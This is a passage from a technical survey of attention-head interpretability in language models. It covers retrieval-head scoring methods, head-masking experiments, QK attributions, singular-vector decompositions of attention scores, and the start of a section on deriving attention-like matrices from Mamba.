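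While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token under two conditions. The token with the head's largest attention weight must lie in the needle, and it must be the same token that the model is generating. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which this happens:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that meets both conditions for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model. The texts ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the needle placed at ten different depths.

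The score depends only on which token gets the most attention. A head that puts 0.5 of its attention on an attention sink and 0.4 on the right token gets no credit, although 0.4 may be enough to copy that token. An induction head could score well without using the question to find the needle, because only the start of the answer requires that search. Once the model has written *Dolores*, an induction head can copy *Park* from the earlier text.

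In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 45 to 73 percent of heads scored zero. About 3 to 6 percent scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and fewer than 5 percent scored above 0.5. Scores for the same heads had correlations above 0.8 between models derived from the same base model. The share of retrieval heads may depend on the number and width of a model's heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) finds that, among models of equal size, those with fewer, wider heads have about as many retrieval heads and retrieve better.

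### Removing retrieval heads

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 percent. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With more masked, the model gave fluent but made-up answers, such as going to the beach. Models with no heads masked sometimes gave made-up answers too, and when they did, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as heads do when no token is relevant.

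The effect extended to more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by up to 23.1 percent, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads hardly changed the model's direct answers from memory, but it made step-by-step reasoning much worse, probably because the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

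Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the masking experiment with random five-character passphrases as needles. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram used a simpler score, based on whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle at the position where the answer begins. A stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle, selected rather different heads. Of the heads selected by either score, only 22 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 percent in OLMo-2 were selected by both. One possible reason is that some heads find the needle and others continue the copying.

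Bayram also disabled part of the mechanism that determines where these heads attend. RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and some pairs rotate so slowly that their angle barely changes over thousands of tokens. Setting the 32 slowest of the 128 coordinates to zero in each retrieval head reduced accuracy to 18 percent, compared with 98 percent when 32 random coordinates were set to zero.

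The heads that copy also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met Wu's two conditions at an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met them at least once. Masking the heads that met the conditions at each step made the model fail almost every needle test, whereas masking an equal number of the heads with the highest average scores did less harm. The comparison favors the changing set, because Lin and colleagues let the model choose a token, then masked exactly the heads that had attended to that token. Even so, the study shows that the figure of under 5 percent describes heads that copy regularly, and that many others copy occasionally.

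### Scoring attention from the question

Many questions about documents have answers that the model must paraphrase or infer. A head may then attend to the right passage and pass on what the model needs, but this doesn't count towards its retrieval score because the attended word differs from the generated one. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, report that the top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle instead of matching its words.

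Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the two words match. Their method, QRHead, measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the passages that contain the evidence:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{ij}$$

The set $q$ contains the question's tokens, and $D^*$ contains the tokens of all the relevant passages. The method requires someone to mark these passages but not to supply the answer. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needles with realistic data, such as 70 questions about long chat histories.

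In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHead heads were also among Wu's top 32. Masking the QRHead set caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking Wu's set caused a much smaller decline, even though Wu's method used that test to select its heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 QRHead heads also did more damage than masking 16 of Wu's, but the gap was smaller with 32.

Zhang and colleagues then used the heads to rank passages by the attention each received from the question. They subtracted the attention each passage received from a dummy question, "N/A", because some passages attract attention whatever the question is. On the chat histories, Wu's heads placed 81.5 percent of the relevant passages among the top five in Llama-3.1-8B. Applying the new score to needle tests raised this to 83.4 percent, and switching to realistic data raised it to 85.6 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B,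 the figures were 70.7, 79.7 and 83.2 percent, so most of that model's improvement came from the new score.

QRHead still scores heads using only attention weights, so two heads with the same attention pattern get the same score even if one adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Scoring the contribution to the answer

Gema and colleagues start from the head's output instead. Their method, LOCOS, applies direct logit attribution to each token a head attends to. If $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the right answer $y$, token $j$ adds

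$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V x_j$$

to the answer's logit through this head. The attention weight is still part of the formula, but a large weight earns nothing unless the vector it multiplies points toward the answer. LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the needle $N$ and subtracts what an average stretch of equal length contributes elsewhere in the text, which has $n$ tokens in total:

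$$S = \sum_{j \in N} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|N|}{n - |N|} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_j$$

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a head in Qwen3-8B, using invented but typical numbers. The text has 3,000 tokens, the needle has 12, and the right answer is a person called Yuki. When the model is about to write *Yuki*, the head gives a weight of only 0.08 to *Kiasma*, the name of a museum. But this token adds 1.3 to the logit of *Yuki*, so its vector would add about 16 at a weight of 1. Another head might give the needle a weight of 0.30 and add nothing to that logit. Ranking by attention would place the second head higher, while LOCOS ranks the first higher.

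The whole needle adds 4.7 to the logit of *Yuki*. The other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3, an average of 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The score therefore measures how concentrated the support for the answer is, and it can be high even when most of that support comes from outside the needle, as it does here.

Gema and colleagues credit the OV circuit with turning *Kiasma* into *Yuki*. But the OV circuit is the same for every text, so it can't store which person a particular text connects with the museum. Earlier layers must already have brought information about Yuki to the position of *Kiasma*. This head gets more from that position than the word itself, like the heads that attend to a period and collect a whole sentence.

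To test the scores, the researchers replaced the queries of the selected heads with an average query, so that those heads could no longer choose tokens by content. They graded the model's answers on NoLiMa with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when an answer matches the right one and 0 when the two share no words. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after disabling them |
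|---|---|
| At random | about 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Wu's score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu's score on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The fourth row uses the LOCOS formula with the attention weight $A_{ij}$ in place of $\phi_j$. This version achieves more than half of LOCOS's improvement over Wu's score on the same data, so much of the gain comes from dropping the word match and comparing the needle with the rest of the text. The rest comes from including the OV circuit. Including it also clearly helped in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, made little difference in two other models, and made the results worse in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, disabling 20 heads chosen by LOCOS left a ROUGE-L of 0.369, compared with only 0.118 for 20 heads chosen by the attention version.

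Since LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, disabling them might hurt the answer whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the needle, and found almost no effect. This control is weaker than it seems, because a head that attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do, also gets a negative score, and removing it should help. Disabling the top LOCOS heads hardly affected arithmetic or the recall of facts from memory, which is better evidence that these heads retrieve, since both tasks also require the model to raise the right answer's logit.

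### Comparing the two repairs

Gema and colleagues did not test QRHead. The closest substitute is the attention version of their score. Both methods add up attention to the relevant passage, but QRHead measures attention from the question's tokens, while the attention version of their score measures it from the answer's tokens.

The two methods seem to find heads at different stages of the process. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the QRHead heads lie in layers 17 to 20 and the top LOCOS heads in layers 29 to 34. The middle layers may locate the passage, while the later ones turn what the model has gathered into an answer. But LOCOS also favors late heads because it uses direct logit attribution, which misses effects that pass through later layers. When the researchers patched heads individually and measured the total effect on the answer, the most important heads were also mostly in the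 upper layers. However, only two of the top ten were also in LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. The LOCOS ranking is therefore better evidence about a group of heads than about any one of them.

LOCOS also doesn't find the most important heads for every task. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, disabling LOCOS's top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 55 to 8 percent. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the heads chosen by Wu's score reduced accuracy more than disabling those chosen by LOCOS. MuSiQue questions probably require some literal copying as well as inference.

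Evidence from vision-language models suggests using both kinds of score together. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models several images and a question about one of them. They ranked heads once by how reliably each head attended most to that image, and again by how well a small trained network could identify the image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

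Zeroing the outputs of heads on both lists, which attended to the right image and carried information about it, reduced accuracy most consistently. Zeroing heads that only attended to the image had a modest effect, and zeroing heads that only carried information about it had little more effect than zeroing random heads. The heads on both lists may have ranked higher on each, which would exaggerate the contrast. Even so, the small effect of heads that only carried information is a reason for caution about the output measure, since a trained network can extract information that the model doesn't use.

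### Using the heads to improve models

If a method has found the right heads, changing or consulting them should help a model more than doing the same with random heads. Two studies from 2026 ran this comparison, one with Wu's heads and one with QRHead.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the intact model to prefer its answers to the masked model's. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, but on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, its score for answers with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3. The training also raised the retrieval scores of the heads that had been masked and left those of the other heads nearly unchanged.

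*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts attention as the model generates text, without changing any parameters. Before each new token, the method averages the attention of the QRHead heads and selects the tokens that together receive at least 95 percent of it. It then adds a constant to the attention scores of those tokens in every head and runs the model again. Dangal and Shakya's intervention also added a constant in all heads and achieved little, but it boosted every function word, whereas *DYSCO* boosts the tokens that the retrieval heads attend to at that step.

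The table compares both methods with versions that used random heads. In the path task, the model has to follow a chain of connections through a long list.

| Method and model | Test and length in tokens | Original model | With random heads | With retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Okazaki, Llama-3.1-8B | HELMET, 128,000 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Ma and Okazaki, Qwen3-8B | HELMET, 128,000 | 44.7 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
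| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 | 43.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Path task, 16,000 | 19 | 20 | 33 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | InfBench multiple choice, 128,000 | 61 | 63 | 66 |

Retrieval heads did better in four of the five comparisons, which supports both ways of identifying them. But random heads produced nearly half of the improvement on LongBench v2, and in Ma and Okazaki's test of Qwen3-8B, random heads did slightly better than retrieval heads at this length, though worse at all shorter ones. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval in Qwen3 involves more heads, so the unmasked ones can compensate and masking doesn't make the answers much worse. They found that models with more concentrated retrieval scores tended to improve more, but they tested only four.

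In the path task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 to about 20 percent as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the QRHead heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5 percent, but the share of attention they gave it had fallen sharply. A plot of these heads would therefore have highlighted the right line of the list while the model gave the wrong answer. Boosting that line helped at 16,000 tokens. At 32,000, it raised accuracy on whole paths only from 1 to 2 percent in Qwen3-8B, but from 21 to 33 percent in the larger Qwen3-32B.

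## Explaining why a head attends where it does

A retrieval score can identify the heads that attend to an answer, but it doesn't explain why they attend there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answers B when asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Some of its heads attend from the end of the prompt to *B* and the tokens after it. These heads could have copied *A* or *C* just as easily, so information about the war stored in the model must have affected where they attended.

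### What attribution graphs left out

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many are active only on text about one recognizable thing, such as the names of aunts and uncles.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used similar features to draw attribution graphs. The nodes of each graph are the features active on one prompt, and each edge gives the amount that one feature adds to another. For these amounts to add up, the computation between features has to be linear, so the researchers froze the attention patterns, treating the attention weights recorded on that prompt as constants. The graphs therefore show what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

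For the question about the war, the graph connected features on and just after *B* to the answer "B" but left out how the model chose between the options. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their graphs essentially useless. Investigating the question manually, they found three features active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features mattered. But they could only guess how the features affected attention.

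### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with a method they call QK attributions. They begin with the autoencoder's version of the residual vector at position $i$:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at this position. The constant $b$ is the same everywhere, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. A head's score before the softmax is a product of the vectors at two positions, so one can insert the sum for each vector and multiply out:

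$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum is the amount that one feature at the query position and one feature at the key position together add to the score.

The table shows a made-up head with two active features at the query position (the end of the prompt) and two at the key position (*1945*). The last number in each product is the interaction $d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_c$.

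| Query feature | Key feature "correct answer" (activation 3) | Key feature "year" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer comes next" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Open bracket" (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 |

The score for *1945* is 3.0, nearly all of it from the match between "answer comes next" and "correct answer". At *1776* and *1865*, only the "year" feature is active, so each scores −0.3. If these were the only three tokens, *1945* would get a weight of 0.93. The two terms in the "year" column are the same for all three tokens, so they don't affect the weights, even though −0.5 is the second-largest number in the table in magnitude.

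Real heads have far more terms. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features at each position, which would give a single head about 10,000 pairs of features for one pair of tokens. Researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

### Head loadings

To know which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the head loading is

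$$\text{loading}_h = A^h_{ij}\; f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\; d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s$$

This counts only the part of a head's contribution that comes from the source feature and points along the target feature.

The calculation becomes unmanageable when the two features are many layers apart. Suppose each layer has ten heads. At every layer, information can pass through one of them or skip attention, which makes 11³ = 1,331 routes across just three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. Several heads can still share an edge, but no edge passes through a chain of heads. But these edges also cross a feedforward layer, which isn't linear, so the numbers for that part may hold only for the prompt being studied.

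### How the model picks B

On the war question, a fairly small set of heads carried the edges from option B to the answer. Their scores depended on "correct answer" features on the key side. On the query side, both the constant term and a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question raised the scores. These heads therefore seem to give extra attention to correct answers at all times, and more so when the model has to give one.

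Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, or turning features up or down by hand. They turned the "correct answer" features down on the key side for option B, and in two other versions they also turned them up for option A or option C. The edits changed the model's answer as the account predicts. Each edit covered the tokens from the content of one option to the content of the next, because the letter *B* comes before *1945* and the model cannot yet represent the option as correct at that point.

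How the model marks *1945* as correct is less clear. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the "end of World War II" in the question, but the autoencoders' errors hid the connections between tokens.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features cannot be the whole explanation. If the question comes after the options, a left-to-right model can't compute which option is correct while processing them. The same problem arises if the question is which of the listed hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, since whether the first option wins depends on the second. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly with the options first, compared with 98.6 percent with the question first. In this model and two smaller ones from the Llama 3 family, nearly the same heads had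 the largest direct effects on the answer in both orders.

The argument rules out "correct answer" features on the options as a general mechanism. The evidence from the heads is weaker, as the post partly acknowledges. It shows which heads write the answer but not what their queries and keys match on, and the same heads could respond to different features in the two orders. It also comes from different models than the one Kamath and colleagues studied.

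### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with *Sally*. QK attributions showed that the heads that carried *Sally* forward gave high scores to names in general and higher ones to names of aunts and uncles. This is looser than the literal induction that the completion suggests, in which the key at *Sally* would encode the preceding token, *Aunt*.

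The information about *Aunt* had reached *Sally* through other heads, which mostly connected an "Aunt" feature on the first *Aunt* to a "last token was Aunt" feature on *Sally*. These heads' attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as *Aunt* or *Mr.* on the key side. A head that seems simply to attend to the previous token may therefore also depend on what that token is. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work, so they don't show how much position and token identity each matter.

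To test this explanation, the researchers turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at *Sally*, but only where the selected heads compute their attention scores. This left the values those heads could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts instead.

They had to make this edit in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They suspect that if they edit fewer, other heads begin attending to *Sally* and make up for the loss, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, fewer than half as many edits were enough for the same effect.

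Several matches can also contribute to the same score. In a prompt that contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary", one match was between "Mary" and "token after Mary", and another was between "name of aunt or uncle" features on both the query and key sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. In a two-by-two table like the one above, the large numbers would lie on the diagonal, so no single pair of query and key directions could account for the score.

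### When the choice of head carries the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that fairly generic features on *banana* fed into both answers, but different heads carried them to the color word in each case. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

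Some heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended to *banana* when the color matched, while discordance heads attended to it when the color didn't match. The combination of banana and yellow features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and the combination of banana and red features did the reverse. When the researchers turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up on the query side, the concordance heads attended less, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

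The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In these cases, whether a head attends to a token matters more than what the head copies from that token. The attention pattern is therefore a good guide to the answer if one knows what kind of head produced it.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues named each head after what it did on one prompt and warned that the names might not hold on other prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of the same model on ordinary text. Their tool finds passages where a head attends strongly, displays QK attributions for any pair of tokens, and similarly breaks down the head's output into features.

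One induction head responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attended from *gleam* to the line break after *dream*. The largest term in its attention score combined a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit copied the line break, as a literal induction head would, so the looser matching happened entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads matched words with their translations or opposites, or *aunt* with *uncle*.

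An earlier study had described another head as helping to measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, it turned out to have three unrelated jobs:

- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behavior already known.
- It joins the pieces of long words, attending from *ability* to *interpret* in *interpretability*.
- It joins the pieces of years, attending from *776* to *1* in *1776*.

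To check whether these cases also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. A head can do several jobs and keep their results distinguishable to later layers, because it can write each result in a different direction. A single neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

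The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999, and the attributions for individual years suggested that this head joins all of them. But when the researchers put every year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that explaining examples one at a time had not revealed.

### The answer-selection head's wider role

None of the passages where the answer-selection head attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, and its attention patterns were hard to interpret. QK attributions suggested that when the model was about to produce some content, the head attended to matching content that earlier layers had marked as relevant, and its OV circuit copied what was stored there. This happened when the model classified the sentiment of a text, followed a dialogue between two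 speakers, or chose between options.

These tasks involved different features, so the head might have been doing several similar jobs. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed features through its key weights. The "correct answer" feature ended up close to other features for relevant content, even though their directions in the residual stream were nearly unrelated. When they did the same with the three-job head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

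They therefore lean toward thinking that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they looked at only a few examples. "Relevant content" is also vague enough to fit many passages after the fact, and they acknowledge that their description isn't precise enough to test. If heads in Llama work similarly, this could explain why the model uses the same heads to answer questions in both orders. Those heads would respond to whatever marks an option as relevant, which need not be a "correct answer" feature.

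### The city that doesn't belong

Another head often attended from one place, person or team to another, with no obvious rule. In one sentence it attended from *Madrid* to *Messi* instead of *Modrić*, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

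The foreign city probably attracts attention mainly because the head gives the other four cities low scores. For example, if each of those four scores 2 points less than the foreign city, the softmax gives the foreign city 65 percent of the attention among the five. With the average subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse a positive relationship.

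This rule explained only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from *Ivory*, in *Ivory Coast*, to the word *a* in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score combined a feature for Ivory Coast with one for Zambia, which seems unrelated to *a*.

The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from *a* to *Chikumbuso* and written Zambia features at the position of *a*. The later head's keys then read those features, another case of K-composition. A plot of the later head therefore shows a country attending to the article *a*, even though the head was in effect comparing two countries.

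To check this, the researchers replaced *Ivory Coast* with other names. With *Zambia*, the weight on *a* fell to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, *Lusaka*, to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head suppresses a match with Zambia. But the median is far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must also have contributed. Since these tests measured attention and not the model's predictions, they don't show what the model uses this head for.

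### Finding the signals without trained features

A head's own weights also provide a way to split its scores. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of paired directions. Applied to the QK circuit, it gives

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each query direction $u_k$ interacts with only one key direction $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. A head with queries of length 64 therefore has at most 64 terms instead of thousands, and these add up exactly to the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found that in GPT-2 small, a few terms usually account for most of the score, which makes them useful for explaining it. In a toy model with known features, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few terms dominated only when relevant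 features were present at both tokens. In Pythia, the scores generally came to depend on fewer terms during training.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used these directions to trace why a head attends to a given token. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components had not written in those directions. A signal is what a component writes in those directions. The method needs only one run of the model and no trained features.

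The softmax is hard to divide among components, so ACC replaces it with a simpler quantity, a token's score minus the average score of the others. The poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* calls this relative attention. In the made-up example, it is 3.0 − (−0.3) = 3.3 for *1945*.

However, an average can hide a strong competitor. Suppose two tokens score 3 and 98 others score −5. Both leaders have a relative attention of 7.9, yet neither gets half of the attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each signal's influence on the actual attention weight. Its version, ACC++, ranks the signals by this influence and removes them one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It also treats each pair of component and direction as a separate signal.

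ACC++ produced much smaller circuits for the task of choosing between *Mary* and *John*. The table gives averages per prompt. The last column shows the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that passed a statistical test.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Signals with a passing description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
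| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A description passed if another language model judged that it fit the signal's strongest examples more often than it fit random examples. This test is lenient, but in Gemma, the largest of the three models, the descriptions of more than two thirds of the signals failed.

Removing signals mainly involves calculating the effect on one head's attention, so it doesn't by itself show that the model's answer depends on them. Franco and colleagues also ablated groups of signals in the running model, which often affected task performance even though the residual vectors hardly changed (their cosine similarity with the originals was about 0.99). ACC++ stops when it reaches a feedforward layer, so it can show that the layer wrote a signal but not what caused the layer to write it.

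The method's most interesting result is that head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, attends to the right name for different reasons depending on whether that name comes first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, *Kelly*, comes second. Four earlier heads marked *Kelly* with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at *to*. When the right name came first, that signal could not identify it, and head 9.9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure. In representative circuits for the two orders, the combined signals that head 9.9 received at *to* had a negative cosine similarity. In both orders the head attends to the right name and copies it, so its attention pattern looks the same.

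The distinction between the two orders mattered much less in Pythia, where the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components across prompts in four languages, but partly different signals.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. They collect keys that match a query on that feature and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

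$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\, k_{+}^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\, k_{-}^\top]$$

The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents the feature. In a small trained head with two known variables, swapping two tokens' keys along the directions for both variables moved all the attention from one token to the other. When the head had too few dimensions to keep the variables apart, the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions. Lee and colleagues also used the method to find category directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, in heads that pick out list items belonging to a given category. The method can estimate how much of a score the chosen features leave unexplained, but it cannot identify features that were not chosen for testing.

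### Competition, errors and shared work

QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A researcher can compute attributions for those tokens too, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. The head could do this by scoring the first kind higher, and looking at one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal the rule. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the softmax across all the features in its dictionary to estimate which would receive the most attention, but in a real text a feature competes only with what is present there. ACC++ handles the competition more directly by recalculating the weights over all the tokens in the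 prompt.

Trained features also miss part of each vector on both the query and key sides. If an autoencoder reproduces every vector in the right direction but at 90 percent of its length, pairs of features account for only 81 percent of the score. The rest comes from terms that involve reconstruction error and have no readable label. In models that use RoPE, the scores also depend on positional information that no feature of the residual stream represents.

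A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each use a combination of heads in an 18-layer model, then trained a version that tied each feature to one head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests that computations are spread across heads, although Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behavior can be understood only by looking at several heads together. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features directly from attention patterns. The result relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, and the simplest form of the method could not reproduce the patterns well with few active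 features.

Another approach replaces the heads with learned units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of these units for Qwen3-1.7B, made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and lists the pairs of query and key features behind each unit's attention. Each unit writes in only one direction, so the units can separate the jobs of a head like the one that joins years and words. But copying many different tokens takes many directions. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods therefore split induction into many units, when it might be easier to understand as one behavior.

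## Recovering an attention matrix from Mamba

The methods described so far start from attention weights that the model computes. Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the transformer, computes no such weights, but researchers have derived token-by-token matrices from its equations and plotted them like attention patterns. The derivation is exact for the central step of a Mamba layer but omits the surrounding steps, and including them can change which tokens the matrix highlights.

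### A running summary of the text

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new token with every one of them. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it once per token. It does this separately for each channel, meaning each coordinate of the vectors that pass through the layer. For one channel with input $x_t$ at position $t$, the state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers, and

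$$h_t = \bar A_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t$$

$\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar B_t$ controls how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ controls how the layer computes the output $y_t$ from the updated state.

Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities for every token. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a selection mechanism that computes them from the input, so a layer can keep some tokens and ignore others, while computation still grows only linearly with text length. The mechanism uses a positive step size $\Delta_t$, with $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$. The learned numbers in $A$ are negative, so a large step erases much of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step near zero skips the token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the simpler update in Mamba's successor,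 Mamba-2, which multiplies the previous state by a single decay factor between 0 and 1.

### Unrolling the recurrence

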